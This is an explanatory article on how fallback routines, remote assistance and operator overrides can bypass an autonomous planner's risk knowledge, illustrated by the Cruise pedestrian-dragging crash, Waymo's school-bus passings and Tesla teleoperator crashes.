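# Safety of fallback routines and operator overrides that bypass an autonomous planner

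## How a command can reach the machine without the planner's knowledge of risk

An autonomous machine, such as a delivery robot, a driverless car or a drone, usually has a planner, which compares possible actions and chooses one subject to goals and safety limits. To avoid harm, the planner uses risk knowledge: tracked objects, maps of obstacles, forbidden zones, rules and estimates of uncertainty. Most such machines can also act on routines that engineers write for when the planner fails, and on commands that people send from a distance. A route is any path by which a command can reach the motors or, for a software agent, the program it operates. A bypass is a route that leaves out some or all of the planner's risk knowledge. It can bring back a hazard that the planner had been avoiding, and it tends to do so when conditions are already bad.

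### What a planner does

A robot delivers parcels around an office building with an open stairwell halfway along one corridor. Its laser scanner sweeps a flat plane just above the floor, so it can't distinguish a descending staircase from more floor. Only a forbidden zone that somebody drew on its map keeps the robot from falling. When an order comes in, the planner generates candidate paths, scores each one mainly by travel time, discards any that enter the forbidden zone, and sends the best remaining path to the motors. If the shortest path takes 40 seconds but enters the zone, and a detour takes 55, the robot takes the detour.

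The forbidden zone is a hard constraint. Engineers can also write safety as a budget. Gao, Gautam and colleagues (2026), in *Physical AI*, a survey of robots that use learned models, give the usual form:

maximise J_R, subject to J_C ≤ d

Here J_R is the expected return on the task (for example, parcels delivered on time), J_C is the expected total of risk costs over a run, and d is the permitted budget. Minimising a cost is the same problem with the sign reversed. Because the budget limits an average, it does not guarantee safety on individual runs, as Gao and colleagues point out. If a fall down the stairs scores 1, everything else scores 0, and d is 0.001, a robot that falls on one trip in a thousand satisfies the constraint.

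A machine can satisfy a hard constraint now and have no way to satisfy it a second later. A robot travelling at 2 metres per second that can brake at 1 metre per second squared needs 2 metres to stop. If it is heading for the stairs and is 1.5 metres from the top step, it is still outside a one-metre forbidden strip, but it will go over the edge whatever it does next. A good planner therefore limits speed and position together and allows for error in its own position estimate. Its knowledge of risk is much more than a list of places to avoid, and a command that reaches the machine by another route can lack any part of it.

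### The other routes, and why engineers build them

Planners fail for ordinary reasons: they run out of computing time, find no action that meets every constraint, or lose the sensor data they depend on. A trolley left beside a stairwell, for example, can make every path either blocked or forbidden. *Automated vehicles* (Kröger and Brettin, 2026) lists nearly 30 reasons why a private automated car might have to give up driving. Some are failures under conditions the car was built for, such as a sensor fault, a software error or a long loss of the radio link. In other cases, the car reaches the limits of those conditions or meets something its designers never considered, such as a passenger doing something foolish.

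A robot that stopped every time planning failed would spend much of its time waiting for a technician. Engineers therefore add fallback routines, which take over when normal planning fails or is no longer considered reliable, and give people a way to intervene. This section covers five routes by which a command can reach the machine without the planner's knowledge of risk.

- A recovery behaviour is a fallback routine meant to free a stuck robot so that normal planning can resume. The delivery robot might back up half a metre, turn on the spot, clear its record of obstacles and try again.
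- A scripted macro is a stored sequence of actions that the machine replays without planning each step again, such as the moves for leaving a charging dock.
- With a language-model fallback, the system asks a large language model to choose or produce an action when the usual method has failed. Samani and Atkeson (2026), in *Maximizing LLM Utility While Managing LLM Fallibility*, count direct control among the eight jobs that such models do in autonomous systems, and cite one that proposes velocity commands for a mobile robot.
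- An operator override is a human command or answer that replaces the machine's own judgement.
- A standby controller is a second and usually simpler controller that takes over from the main one. Gao and colleagues describe a version called Simplex, in which an advanced controller hands over to a backup that engineers have verified. It needs a known region from which the backup can still recover, enough warning to cover sensing and switching delays, and rules for handing control back.

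Humans can command road vehicles in two ways, which differ in how much the planner stays involved. *Teleoperation Operational Design Domain based on Minimal Risk Maneuver Capability* (Brettin, Salem and colleagues, 2026) uses the definitions in J3016, the vocabulary for automated driving that the engineering body SAE maintains. In remote assistance, a distant human gives information or advice to a vehicle that still drives itself. In remote driving, the human directly steers, brakes or accelerates the vehicle, which does not even need an automated driving system on board.

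None of these routes is necessarily a bypass. A recovery behaviour that checks the map before it reverses still has information about the forbidden zone, and advice from a remote assistant may pass through the planner like any other goal. Whether a route bypasses the planner's knowledge of risk depends on what information reaches it and which component has final control over the command.

### Four ways to lose the knowledge

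In the simplest case, the command comes from a routine or model that never receives the planner's knowledge of risk. The macro for leaving the dock contains the commands "reverse two metres, turn left" and has no input for a map, so it becomes unsafe if someone moves the dock next to the stairs. A language model given the text "trolley ahead, open floor to the left" may well send the robot left, even if the text omits a hazard there. Checking the model's output helps only if the check has access to the missing fact. Gao and colleagues describe RoboGuard, which protects robots run by language models by turning general rules into specific ones for each scene. For example, if a person is standing in an area, that area becomes off limits. RoboGuard produces no rule for a hazard that is missing from the scene description.

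Human operators have the same difficulty. Kröger and Brettin point out that when a car has stopped, the remote operator's main source of information is the car's own sensing and driving system. If a sensor fault caused the stop, the operator is relying on data from that same faulty sensor.

Other systems had the information about risk but erased it or let it go out of date. Clearing the obstacle record is a sensible way to remove phantom obstacles, but it also deletes the stairwell zone if the software keeps that zone in the same record. Outdated information is harder to notice. Gao and colleagues give the timing for a controller that takes 100 milliseconds to compute a batch of actions and sends one every 20 milliseconds. The first action relies on an observation that is 100 milliseconds old, and the observation's age grows by 20 milliseconds with each later action in the batch. By the third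 action it is 140 milliseconds old, and a machine moving at 2 metres per second travels 28 centimetres in that time. A safety filter, which checks each command just before execution, does not fix this if it reads the same old position estimate as the planner.

An operator's command can also overrule the planner when the planner's knowledge of a risk is correct. For example, the delivery robot reports "path blocked by forbidden zone", and a busy operator presses "proceed". The button is useful because maps go out of date, and a person may be able to see that the stairwell now has a gate across it. The German rules that Kröger and Brettin describe are an awkward compromise. A stranded car can ask the remote operator for an alternative manoeuvre, which the operator executes if the automated system accepts it, but the operator may also remove that check by deactivating the system if necessary.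 Under the stricter Swiss rules, if the automated system cannot move the car away itself, only a driver on site may do so.

Software can also overrule a planner. Samani and Atkeson describe a household robot that used information from a language model about where people usually keep things. When the system combined that information with its own running estimate of where objects were, average planning and execution time in simulation fell by 62.7% compared with a baseline without it. A variant that let the model update those estimates directly failed in three of five simulated trials. The model's information was useful as one input but much less useful as a replacement for the rest, though five trials is very few and the estimates concerned lost objects rather than dangers.

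Finally, a wrong diagnosis can trigger a routine designed for a different problem. If the robot's front wheel drops over the top step and its drive wheels slip, the monitoring software might classify this as "stuck on carpet" and respond with a burst of forward power. Gao and colleagues describe a robot hand that closes without securing a cup. The position estimate may have been out of date, the grip unsuitable, or the motion late. Each cause needs a different remedy, and the empty hand alone does not identify the cause. The best-known case on the road is a Cruise robotaxi that misread a collision and pulled over with a pedestrian underneath.

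### Stopping, recovering and carrying on

Gao and colleagues distinguish three things a successful fallback may have achieved. Safe-state recovery removes the immediate hazard, task recovery restores the conditions for reaching the goal, and task resumption continues the work. For the delivery robot, backing away from the top step and standing still is safe-state recovery. Working out where it is and restoring the forbidden zone to its map is task recovery. Setting off again with the parcel is task resumption, and a robot that does this before restoring its map enters the same corridor with less information than it had the first time. Restarting the software is not enough, because saved estimates describe the world before the trouble began. The robot needs fresh observations before it can reuse its old plan.

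Stopping is not always safe either. A legged robot that freezes in mid-stride may fall over, and an arm that loses power may drop its load. Machinery standards therefore distinguish three kinds of stop: cutting power immediately, stopping under control and then cutting power, and stopping under control with the power left on.

For road vehicles, the J3016 definition quoted by Brettin and colleagues describes a minimal risk condition as a "stable, stopped condition" to which a user or an automated driving system may bring a vehicle to reduce the risk of a crash when a trip cannot or should not continue. A minimal risk manoeuvre aims to reach that condition. A car that halts in a live motorway lane can be in a minimal risk condition, though hardly anyone would call it safe. Brettin and colleagues therefore distinguish a minimal risk condition from a "safe state", in which a system "does not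 pose an unreasonable risk".

They add that a manoeuvre carried out without analysing the surroundings does not deserve the name, because it was chosen without comparing risks. Several of the same researchers had earlier simulated a remotely driven car that loses its connection on an urban road and brakes in a straight line, a route that takes no account of the vehicle following it. They varied the braking and the following driver's reaction time, and concluded that on their assumptions this fallback can be unsafe.

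The newest international rules also leave open where the car should stop. United Nations (2026) notified governments on 30 July 2026 of a draft regulation on automated driving systems, which counts as adopted unless more than one-fifth of the contracting parties object within six months. The draft uses a more modest name, "mitigated risk condition". According to a summary of proposed guidance in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document*, the requirements set out when a vehicle must reach this condition but specify neither the process nor the end state, which might be a stop in lane, a stop on the shoulder or the nearest parking spot. SAE's *ADS* (2026), a comment on the reporting rules from April of that year, observes that the rules neither required manufacturers to report a successful stop in an unsafe place nor defined such a place.

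The rules for leaving the stopped state are even less detailed. Under the European Union regulation that Kröger and Brettin cite, a fully automated vehicle may leave a minimal risk condition only after its own checks, or a human operator, confirm that the cause has gone. What happens next is largely unspecified, and they found nothing on the case where the cause persists. In two sessions with at most eight participants, they worked through five causes of a stop using branching yes-or-no questions. Many branches ended with the car temporarily back in traffic, sometimes with a partly defective driving system.

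### How much of the danger comes from the rare route

A route that handles few actions can still cause most of the harm. If w is the share of actions that take a given route and p is the chance that an action on that route causes harm, then the total risk per action is the sum over all routes:

R = w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + w₃p₃ + …

Suppose the planner handles 99% of the delivery robot's actions and causes harm once per million actions, while a fallback handles the other 1% and causes harm once per thousand. Over 100 million actions, the planner's 99 million would cause 99 harmful events and the fallback's one million would cause 1,000, so the fallback would account for about 91% of the harmful events.

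With these figures, a perfect planner would prevent 99 events in 100 million actions. Halving the fallback's rate would prevent 500. At a 1% share, a fallback becomes the larger source of harm as soon as its rate is more than 99 times the planner's. (The sum counts every harm alike, so an engineer who cares about the difference between a scuffed wall and a broken leg should weight each event by its severity.)

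Some of the harm under the fallback comes from the situations in which it runs, so the thousandfold gap does not measure how bad the fallback itself is. The fallback has to deal with the trolley beside the stairwell when a sensor is dirty, while the planner runs in empty corridors. Samani and Atkeson state the general rule for language models that an estimate of reliability holds only for the model, the machine and the kinds of inputs that produced the evidence. Their example is an optimisation program that calls its language model only when its own search stalls, so all its evidence about the model comes from stalled searches.

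The fair comparison is between the fallback and the other actions available in the same situation. Suppose that in those same jams, standing still and calling a technician leads to harm once in 100,000 times, because somebody occasionally trips over the robot. A fallback that causes harm once in 1,000 times is then a hundred times as likely to cause harm as waiting, and it should be removed. During a fire alarm, with the robot blocking the exit, waiting might cause harm once in 200 times, and the same fallback becomes the better choice. Sometimes there may be no good choice. Kröger and Brettin describe operators who must either leave a car in an unacceptable position or accept an unacceptable risk to move it.

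These rates are also hard to measure because the route is rarely used. Gao and colleagues give the standard approximation that after n independent trials with no failures, the failure rate could still be as high as about 3/n at 95% confidence. Showing that a fallback causes harm less than once in 1,000 uses therefore takes about 3,000 uses without harm. If the fallback handles 1% of actions, the robot must take about 300,000 actions to reach that number. Showing that the fallback matches the planner's rate of one in a million would take about 300 million actions. A filter that corrects the fallback's commands can also hide its faults. For a language model that controls a machine directly, Samani and Atkeson recommend recording each command before any filter alters it, then testing whether the original command would have led to failure. They recommend a physical trial where that is safe and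 otherwise a simulation validated for the operating conditions.

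## The Cruise robotaxi that pulled over with a pedestrian underneath

Cruise, a company about 79% owned by General Motors, began running driverless taxis in San Francisco in September 2021. At about 9.29 pm on 2 October 2023, one of its cars ran over a woman whom another vehicle had just struck. The car, which had nobody on board, stopped and then pulled over with her underneath. Cruise had designed this fallback routine to move its cars out of traffic after a collision.

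The main evidence is a report by the law firm Quinn Emanuel, with a technical analysis by the engineering consultancy Exponent attached. Cruise (2024) filed both with California's utilities regulator. Quinn Emanuel mostly examined what Cruise had told officials, while Exponent examined why the car behaved as it did. *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (Koopman, 2024) merged the timelines from both reports and drew safety lessons that were outside the two firms' scope. Cruise paid for both reports and redacted much of Exponent's, and Koopman advises readers to assume that they present the company as favorably as possible.

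### From the crosswalk to the final stop

The Cruise car and a Nissan with a human driver were waiting side by side at a red light, with the Cruise car on the right. After the light turned green, the woman entered the crosswalk on the far side of the junction against a "Do Not Walk" signal. She crossed the Cruise car's lane and stopped in the Nissan's, with oncoming traffic blocking her way. The Nissan's driver hit her without braking and later fled. The times below start from when the Cruise car touched her.

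| Seconds | Event |
|---|---|
| −38.3 | The Cruise car detects the woman, classes her as a pedestrian and starts tracking her |
| −7.9 | She steps into the crosswalk |
| −5.3 | She leaves the Cruise car's lane |
| −4.8 | The car's predicted paths for her and the Nissan are consistent with a collision |
| −2.9 | The Nissan hits her at 21.7 mph; the Cruise car is travelling at 17.6 mph |
| −2.0 | The Cruise car loses steady track of her, and identifies her only on and off until −0.3 |
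| −0.78 | She lands in the Cruise car's lane, 21.5 feet ahead of it |
| −0.25 | The car starts braking and steering, at 19.1 mph |
| 0 | Its front bumper hits her at 18.6 mph |
| 0.23 | Its left front wheel runs over her |
| 1.78 | It stops |
| 1.83 | It starts to move again |
| 3.8 | Traction control activates as her body resists the car's movement |
| 5.8 | A mismatch between wheel rotations triggers another fallback |
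| 8.8 | The car comes to rest for good |

The car first stopped for about a twentieth of a second, then dragged the pedestrian about 20 feet over the next seven seconds, at up to 7.7 mph.

### How the software turned a run-over into a side impact

After a collision, Cruise's collision software estimated its severity and used that estimate to choose a stopping manoeuvre. According to Exponent, the estimate was based partly on what kind of object the car had hit and which side of the car had hit it. The software sorted objects into motor vehicles and "vulnerable road users", meaning people outside vehicles. It put anything it could not identify in the second group, so the car responded as if it had hit a person.

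The software misjudged where the impact had occurred because it relied on the object's tracked position just before contact. By then the woman was so close to the front of the car that the laser scanners supplying the track could detect only one raised leg, bent out towards the next lane. The resulting track placed her beside the car, so the software recorded a side impact.

After a frontal impact, the car would have made an emergency stop and stayed where it was. For a side impact with a person, the software used a milder response called an "outermost lane stop", in which the car pulls over to the edge of the road. Cruise's reason for this distinction does not appear in the unredacted text, but a plausible one is that a person hit by the side of a car usually falls clear of it.

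The car should still have stayed put, because it was already in the outermost lane. But its map mislabelled the edge of that lane, so the system rejected the car's position and moved to find a better one. Exponent called the side-impact error the root cause of the movement and the map error a contributing factor. Koopman argues that maps will always contain some mistakes, so a post-crash routine has to be safe in spite of them.

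Exponent and Koopman seem to disagree about whether losing track of the woman mattered, but both can be right. Exponent concluded that the car's intermittent identification of her as a pedestrian did not contribute to the pull-over, because the car treated every non-vehicle the same way. Koopman objects that the car behaved as though it had forgotten a pedestrian whom another vehicle had just hit a few feet away. Exponent's conclusion is about the label "pedestrian", while Koopman's objection is about where she was and what had happened to her. Exponent also found that the car's inaccurate tracking of her contributed to the side-impact error.

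Cruise had given the software a cautious default for the label, but apparently none for the position. If the software had treated an object lost near the front bumper as under the car until evidence showed otherwise, the car would probably not have moved.

### What the pull-over bypassed

The car's own automated driving system planned and carried out the pull-over, not a crude backup controller without access to the sensors. Cruise blacked out most of Exponent's description of the planner, so exactly what information the collision software passed to it is not public. But the manoeuvre clearly went ahead without the most important information, that a person was under the car.

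The system had some of that knowledge earlier but lost it. It had tracked the woman for about 36 seconds, and one of its cameras had captured the Nissan hitting her. The car pulled over anyway. Koopman argues that, given this recent history, it should at least have had to get approval from remote staff before moving.

The car's sensors picked up other evidence that never reached the planner in a usable form. The woman's feet and lower legs were visible to the wide-angle camera on the left side from the impact until the final stop. The anti-lock brakes also activated as the front wheel ran over her. Exponent found that the software briefly detected her legs while she was under the car but did not classify or track them, so the planner had no tracked person there to take into account. The pull-over was a partial bypass because the planner was working, but with a false account of the collision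 and a false map of the lane.

A second fallback, meant for faulty hardware, ended the dragging. According to Exponent, the left rear wheel rotated at a different speed from the others as the woman's body resisted the car's movement. In Koopman's timeline, the left front wheel was also spinning. At 5.8 seconds, the accumulated difference in rotation put the car into what Cruise called a degraded state, in which a malfunction limits how the car can continue.

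According to Quinn Emanuel's report, excerpted in The Autopian's *Internal Report Shows Cruise Didn't Think Its Robotaxi Dragging a Pedestrian Was a Big Enough Deal to Fix the Cars*, the diagnostic software had reported a failed wheel-speed sensor. The sensor had not failed, and Exponent found no hardware fault that could have contributed to the crash, so the car stopped because of a wrong diagnosis.

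This was lucky, since the routine allowed the car to travel up to 100 feet, or a full block, to find a place to stop. It might well have done so if the woman had been lying clear of the wheels. The stop was also slow. Exponent called it "immediate", but Koopman points out that Cruise's own definitions describe a gradual slowing, which fits the three seconds it took. A check for unexplained resistance could have stopped the car without recognising a person, and the traction-control event came two seconds before the car entered the degraded state.

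### The remote staff and what they could see

Contractors in Arizona monitored Cruise's cars and could assist them. They connected to this car's video and audio within five seconds of the impact, by which time it was already pulling over. According to Cruise's notes from interviews more than a week later, one operator saw the woman flung onto the bonnet and recalled, "You could see and hear the bumps." Another saw the car already heading for the side of the road. Quinn Emanuel could not interview either of them, so these accounts are unverified.

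The car did not need anyone's permission to pull over, and it waited 0.05 seconds before doing so. A remote check could have helped only if the car had waited a few seconds for the connection and then for as long as a person needed to understand the scene. According to notes from a Cruise meeting the next morning, the car pulled over because remote staff had called the event a "minor collision". Exponent's analysis does not support that explanation, because it traces the choice of manoeuvre to the car's onboard software.

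The remote staff's observations were also slow to reach the people who needed them. Koopman found no sign that anyone at Cruise called the emergency services; a bystander called them about two minutes after the crash. Responders arrived about six minutes later and asked the remote staff to keep the car still while they freed the woman. At 3.45 am, more than six hours after the crash, an engineer who had looked at the remote centre's data told colleagues that the car had moved with her underneath.

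Even after that, Cruise staff kept telling reporters that the car had stopped completely immediately after hitting her. California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended the company's driverless permit on 24 October, partly because, it said, Cruise had not disclosed the second movement. Quinn Emanuel concluded that staff had probably played or tried to play the full video for the department, but that connection problems may well have kept officials from seeing the dragging, which nobody at Cruise described to them aloud.

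### The hit-and-run driver and the design of the car

The first of two explanations for the woman's injuries starts with the human driver. Quinn Emanuel wrote that the accident would never have happened without the hit-and-run driver, and Cruise made the same point when it released the reports. The police found the Nissan's driver most at fault.

Exponent added that a reasonable human driver in the Cruise car's place would probably have hit the woman too. It estimated that drivers take 2 to 3 seconds to respond to an unexpected hazard at night, and that stopping from this speed takes another 1.1 to 1.2 seconds. A human would therefore have needed at least 3.1 seconds to stop, but the Cruise car hit the woman only 2.9 seconds after the Nissan did.

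The other reading puts more weight on the robotaxi's design. Koopman agrees that the Nissan's driver behaved badly but finds several faults in the Cruise car's driving before the impact. While the woman was crossing its lane, the car accelerated from about 5.5 to 13.5 mph because it predicted she would be out of the way by the time it arrived. Koopman thinks this may have broken a California rule that requires drivers to slow down or otherwise take care when approaching someone in a crosswalk. The car had also predicted that the woman and the Nissan would follow paths consistent with a collision, but it did not treat this as a warning.

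Koopman's claim that the car had time to avoid her completely is weaker than the case that it could have hit her less hard. Exponent calculated that, to avoid her, the car would have had to request braking the instant she landed in its lane, with no time to recognise her. It did not brake until half a second later, and had slowed by only 0.5 mph when it hit her.

None of this settles who was responsible for the dragging. The Nissan driver's actions explain how the woman ended up in front of the Cruise car, but not why the car drove off again with her underneath after it had stopped. Exponent and Koopman largely agree on that point. Exponent concluded that an alert human driver would have noticed an impact and would not have continued without investigating.

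The legal scholar Smith, in *On Cruise's Crash (and Quinn's Report)*, worries that "a driverless car dragged a pedestrian" has become shorthand for the whole event, because it leaves out the driver who fled. The objection is fair, but focusing on the dragging is more useful for designing a fallback, since an automated car will sometimes have to deal with the results of other people's bad driving.

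### The recall and what the fix changed

The day after the crash, Cruise's engineers asked whether to ground the fleet until they could improve its detection of pedestrians close to or underneath a car. According to Quinn Emanuel, the chief executive and chief operating officer decided that the data did not justify grounding the fleet, and the chief executive reportedly called the crash an "edge case".

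Cruise paused its driverless fleet on 26 October and recalled the software a week later. Cruise's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 23E-086* (2023) covers 950 vehicles and estimates that all of them had the defect. Cruise said the collision detection system could make a car pull over "when a pullover is not the desired post-collision response", such as after a collision with a pedestrian low on the ground in the car's path.

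This wording describes the problem as a wrong choice between two acceptable responses. It leaves out Koopman's main objection, which is to a car moving at all without human approval after hitting someone.

The remedy was an update to the collision detection system. Cruise stated that a car with the update would have remained stationary on 2 October, but the recall documents contain no explanation of what changed. Engineers may have improved the estimate of where an impact occurred, made the car stay still whenever that estimate was uncertain, or both. A better estimate might still fail in another unusual collision, whereas a rule for uncertain cases would cover collisions that nobody had anticipated.

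Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023) estimates that the problem might cause one collision with a risk of serious injury per 10 million to 100 million miles. The fleet had driven a little over five million miles, so the estimate implies between 0.05 and 0.5 such collisions, and there had been one. A single collision cannot refute the estimate, but it fits the higher rates in that range better. Comparable situations were so rare that Cruise took about three weeks to find them in past driving data and simulation.

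There is little public evidence that the fix works. NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2025), the closing summary of the federal vehicle safety regulator's investigation, repeats Cruise's statement about the update but reports no independent test of it. By then Cruise had stopped doing business. The regulator had also reviewed 1,113 reports of conflicts with pedestrians. Five involved a collision and three of those caused an injury, which is too few to show much about how the cars behave after a crash.

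### Whether the car should simply have stayed stopped

A rule that cars stay where they are after a collision would have spared the woman the dragging. But stopping and staying put also has drawbacks as a general rule for automated cars in trouble. *When Stopping Fails* (Tandon, Tapia Lopez and colleagues, 2026) illustrates them with a collection of incidents.

In Austin in 2026, a robotaxi reportedly stopped in the road near a shooting that killed three people and put 14 in hospital. It blocked an ambulance until emergency workers steered it out of the way by hand. San Francisco's transport agency complained in 2023 of repeated unplanned stops that held up buses, light rail and streetcars. About ten robotaxis stopped at once in the narrow streets of the city's North Beach neighbourhood and could not clear the road. Cars that pulled over during severe weather in Austin partly blocked traffic,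 including at a ramp.

The review cannot show how often this happens, because Tandon and colleagues compiled it from press reports, city documents and a hearing, without a count of the stops that caused no trouble. They also do not establish whether a blocked ambulance made anyone's injuries worse. They mention a pedestrian pinned under an automated car's tyre and blame the car's sudden stop for the extra harm. If they mean the Cruise crash, they are wrong, because the extra harm came from the car moving again.

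Most of these cars had not hit anyone, so the incidents are stronger evidence against a rule of stopping when in doubt than against a rule of staying stopped after hitting a person. After a crash like the one in San Francisco, the ambulance is coming to the car itself, so clearing the lane helps much less, and a person may be trapped under the car.

Koopman suggests that public criticism of stranded robotaxis may have encouraged Cruise to make its cars clear the road quickly. The North Beach stoppage in August 2023 cannot explain the original design, because the recall covers software going back to October 2021, but earlier complaints might have contributed to it.

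### What a rule for moving after a crash would need to know

Moving reduces the expected harm only if

p × D < B

where p is the chance that someone is under or against the car, D is the harm that moving would then cause, and B is the harm from blocking the road for as long as the car stays. Suppose that D is 1, that ten seconds in an ordinary lane at night costs one-millionth of that, and that ten minutes in front of an ambulance costs one-hundredth. (These numbers are invented for illustration.) If the car has just hit a person and cannot locate her, p might be one-half, and moving is wrong in both situations. If a firefighter has looked underneath and p has fallen to one in 10,000, the car should move for the ambulance.

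The firefighter's check matters because it changes p. Waiting a few seconds does very little harm and may provide information, while the harm from blocking the road grows with time. This supports Koopman's proposal that a car should wait briefly for remote assistance after a collision, even if that holds up traffic.

Under this rule, the car could move only if the system had a current position for everyone it was tracking shortly before the crash. Koopman would require the positions of all vulnerable road users to be unambiguous, including anyone who might be under the car. Losing track of a person near the bumper should count as a reason to stay stopped, even if the scanners detect clear space ahead. The space under and close to the car also needs its own check, because the car's body blocks its sensors there. Cruise's laser scanners had mostly stopped detecting the woman while her legs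 were still visible in a side camera's view.

The rule would also need some measure of confidence in the diagnosis. A side impact inferred from poor tracking data should not permit the same movement as one that several sensors confirm. The car also needs to determine whether it is blocking an ambulance or a railway line, or merely causing inconvenience. In San Francisco it was already in its target lane, so moving had little benefit to justify the risk. If the car does move, it should stop at once when it meets any unexplained resistance at the wheels, and stay stopped until someone has looked.

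Either someone on the scene or a remote operator could be allowed to release the car. Someone on the scene can look underneath and may know that an ambulance needs to get past. A remote operator is usually available sooner, and after a later robotaxi collision in Santa Monica, a remote agent directed the car to the curb. But an operator who relies on the car's cameras needs the views that could reveal a trapped person and a record of what just happened. The three-second clip that the Cruise car sent to Arizona showed only the collision, and the 14-second video that followed three minutes later didn't show the dragging either.

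## The remote answer that sent a stopped Waymo past a school bus

Cars run by Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, can send questions to remote staff when they encounter a situation they can't resolve. On 12 January 2026, a Waymo car in Austin, Texas, stopped for a school bus that was picking up children and sent a remote agent a question about the bus. The agent answered incorrectly, and the car drove past the bus. Unlike the Cruise car in San Francisco, which pulled over without waiting for a human, this car waited for the agent's answer, but that answer made it less safe.

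### What happened on East Oltorf Street

The fullest account so far is *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary report from the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), a federal agency that investigates accidents and recommends changes but cannot enforce them. The westbound bus had stopped in the right-hand lane of an undivided road with two through-lanes in each direction. Its red lights were flashing, and its two driver's-side stop arms were extended. Texas law requires drivers approaching a bus with these signals on to stop and stay stopped.

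At about 7.55 am, in daylight and clear weather, the empty Waymo approached from the opposite direction and was the first vehicle to stop. Three cars then passed the bus in the lane next to it. The Waymo sent remote assistance the prompt "is this a school bus with active signals?" Another car went by on the Waymo's right. An agent in Novi, Michigan, then answered "No", and the Waymo drove past the bus while the stop arms were still out. A car behind it did the same. There was no crash.

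The agent's answer was wrong, but nobody has yet established why. The NTSB is still investigating and has named no probable cause, so the headline of School Bus Fleet's *NTSB Determines Human Error Led to Waymo’s Illegal School Bus Passing* (2026) goes too far. Poor or delayed video could have hidden the lights. Four cars driving past the bus may have made it look as if loading was over. The prompt may also have contributed, since it combined two questions, so a "No" could mean either "not a school bus" or "signals off".

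The NTSB has not published what the agent could see, how confidently the car's software had detected the signals, or whether the car checked the answer against its own camera data. That check matters for design because the arms stayed out the whole time, so the evidence against the answer was in front of the car as it pulled away.

### The passings that the answer does not explain

By mid-January, the Austin school district had counted 24 illegal school bus passings by Waymo cars, according to FOX 7 Austin's *Austin ISD parents concerned after Waymo cars caught illegally passing school buses*. Atlanta's schools had recorded nine since May 2025, according to Blad (2026) in *Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities*. The NTSB has described a remote agent's answer in only one of these cases, and Waymo's explanation for many of the others doesn't involve remote staff.

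Waymo gave that explanation in December 2025, when it recalled the software in 3,067 vehicles. The filing, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), describes a fault in the planner. Waymo's cars have features that keep them from obstructing priority vehicles, including school buses. In August 2025, the company released software that changed how the cars predict what other road users will do. As a result, the software sometimes classified a car waiting for a school bus as blocking the bus or another priority vehicle. The car then drove on to get out of the way, although the bus still had its lights flashing or its stop arm out.

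Waymo dates the first known case to 22 September 2025. Its engineers found the cause in October, and between 5 and 17 November the company installed new software that no longer prioritizes clearing the way over staying stopped for a school bus. Waymo linked 12 citations to the fault and reported no collisions.

In a letter on file with NHTSA, the Austin district counted 19 passings since the start of the school year, five of them after Waymo had assured the district on 5 November that the updates were in place. Those five are weak evidence that the correction failed, since some cars did not receive it until 17 November. The later violations, which FOX 7 Austin lists on 11, 13 and 19 December and 12 January, are stronger evidence. In early December, the district lent Waymo seven buses of different makes for a four-hour test with two Waymo cars. The district's transport director said two or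 three more violations followed, according to School Transportation News' *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses*.

On 6 November 2026, NHTSA opened a recall query, RQ26006, into 2,895 Waymo vehicles to determine whether the software fix was adequate and what caused the incidents that followed it. Most of the incidents NHTSA has identified happened after Waymo finished installing the new software, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026). Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026) points out that NHTSA kept the totals confidential and that a query is not a finding that the fix failed. The rate of violations could have fallen even if most came after the repair, because only about nine weeks separated the wide release of the faulty software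 from the end of the repair, and the period since then is much longer.

Waymo replied that it had made "significant improvements" and had received no citations since March 2026. This is encouraging but hard to interpret, because schools close for the summer and a citation requires someone to detect the violation. Austin has cameras on all 519 of its buses, but Koopman notes in *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents* that reports in Atlanta depend on an observer happening to be there.

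Whether Waymo's cars are worse than human drivers around school buses is also unsettled. The company's safety chief said he was confident they were better, according to CBS News' *NTSB opens investigation into Waymo robotaxis for improperly passing school buses*. Koopman roughly estimates that they were perhaps ten times worse. Austin had issued more than 7,000 violations to vehicles of all kinds, and Waymo's 24 were about 0.3% of the total. Waymo's cars therefore did worse than average if they made up less than 0.3% of the vehicles that came upon a stopped school bus. Neither side has published that share.

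### Advising a car and driving it from a distance

Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026), posted in February, describes the role of its remote staff in its title. In a letter to Senator Ed Markey that month, quoted in Electrek's *Tesla remote operator crashed a ‘Robotaxi’ in Houston, NHTSA data shows* (2026), the company wrote that it had not used remote driving and that its agents give guidance the car can accept or reject. Nobody in Michigan operated the steering or accelerator in the Austin incident, so by this description the agent was giving remote assistance.

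But advice can have the same effect as a command. A remote answer can replace an estimate that the planner's choice depends on, such as whether a bus's signals are active. The car may then steer smoothly and keep its distance from other traffic while doing something the planner would have ruled out under the original estimate. In this case, the car's only reason to stay stopped was its estimate that the signals were on, and the remote answer replaced that estimate.

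The standard definition of remote assistance, which Brettin and colleagues quote from J3016, also emphasizes movement. It gives the purpose of the advice as "to facilitate trip continuation" when the automated system meets a situation it cannot manage. An agent who spends a shift helping stuck cars continue may come to expect that the right answer is usually the one that gets the car moving. No public evidence shows that this happened in Austin, but the possibility is worth testing with staged scenes in which the right answer is to wait.

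With remote driving, the human replaces the planner's choice of action as well as its estimates. Tesla lets its remote operators drive a robotaxi at less than 10 mph, according to *Tesla reveals two Robotaxi crashes involving teleoperators* (2026), and its reports to NHTSA contain three crashes that happened while they were doing so:

- In Austin in July 2025, the automated system would not move forward. A remote operator took control, turned left, mounted a curb and hit a metal fence at 8 mph.
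- In Austin in January 2026, the safety monitor in the car asked for help with navigation. A remote operator took over and drove into a temporary construction barricade at 9 mph.
- In Houston in May 2026, a car had stopped on a dead-end road. As a remote operator was getting it out, it went onto a grassy slope and hit a hidden tree stump at 2 mph.

The Houston crash injured nobody, and neither of the Austin cars had passengers. Tesla calls the person in Houston a "remote assistance operator" in its account of the crash, but lists a remote operator as the driver in the form. The two terms are easy to confuse, so it helps to ask what the person could make the car do.

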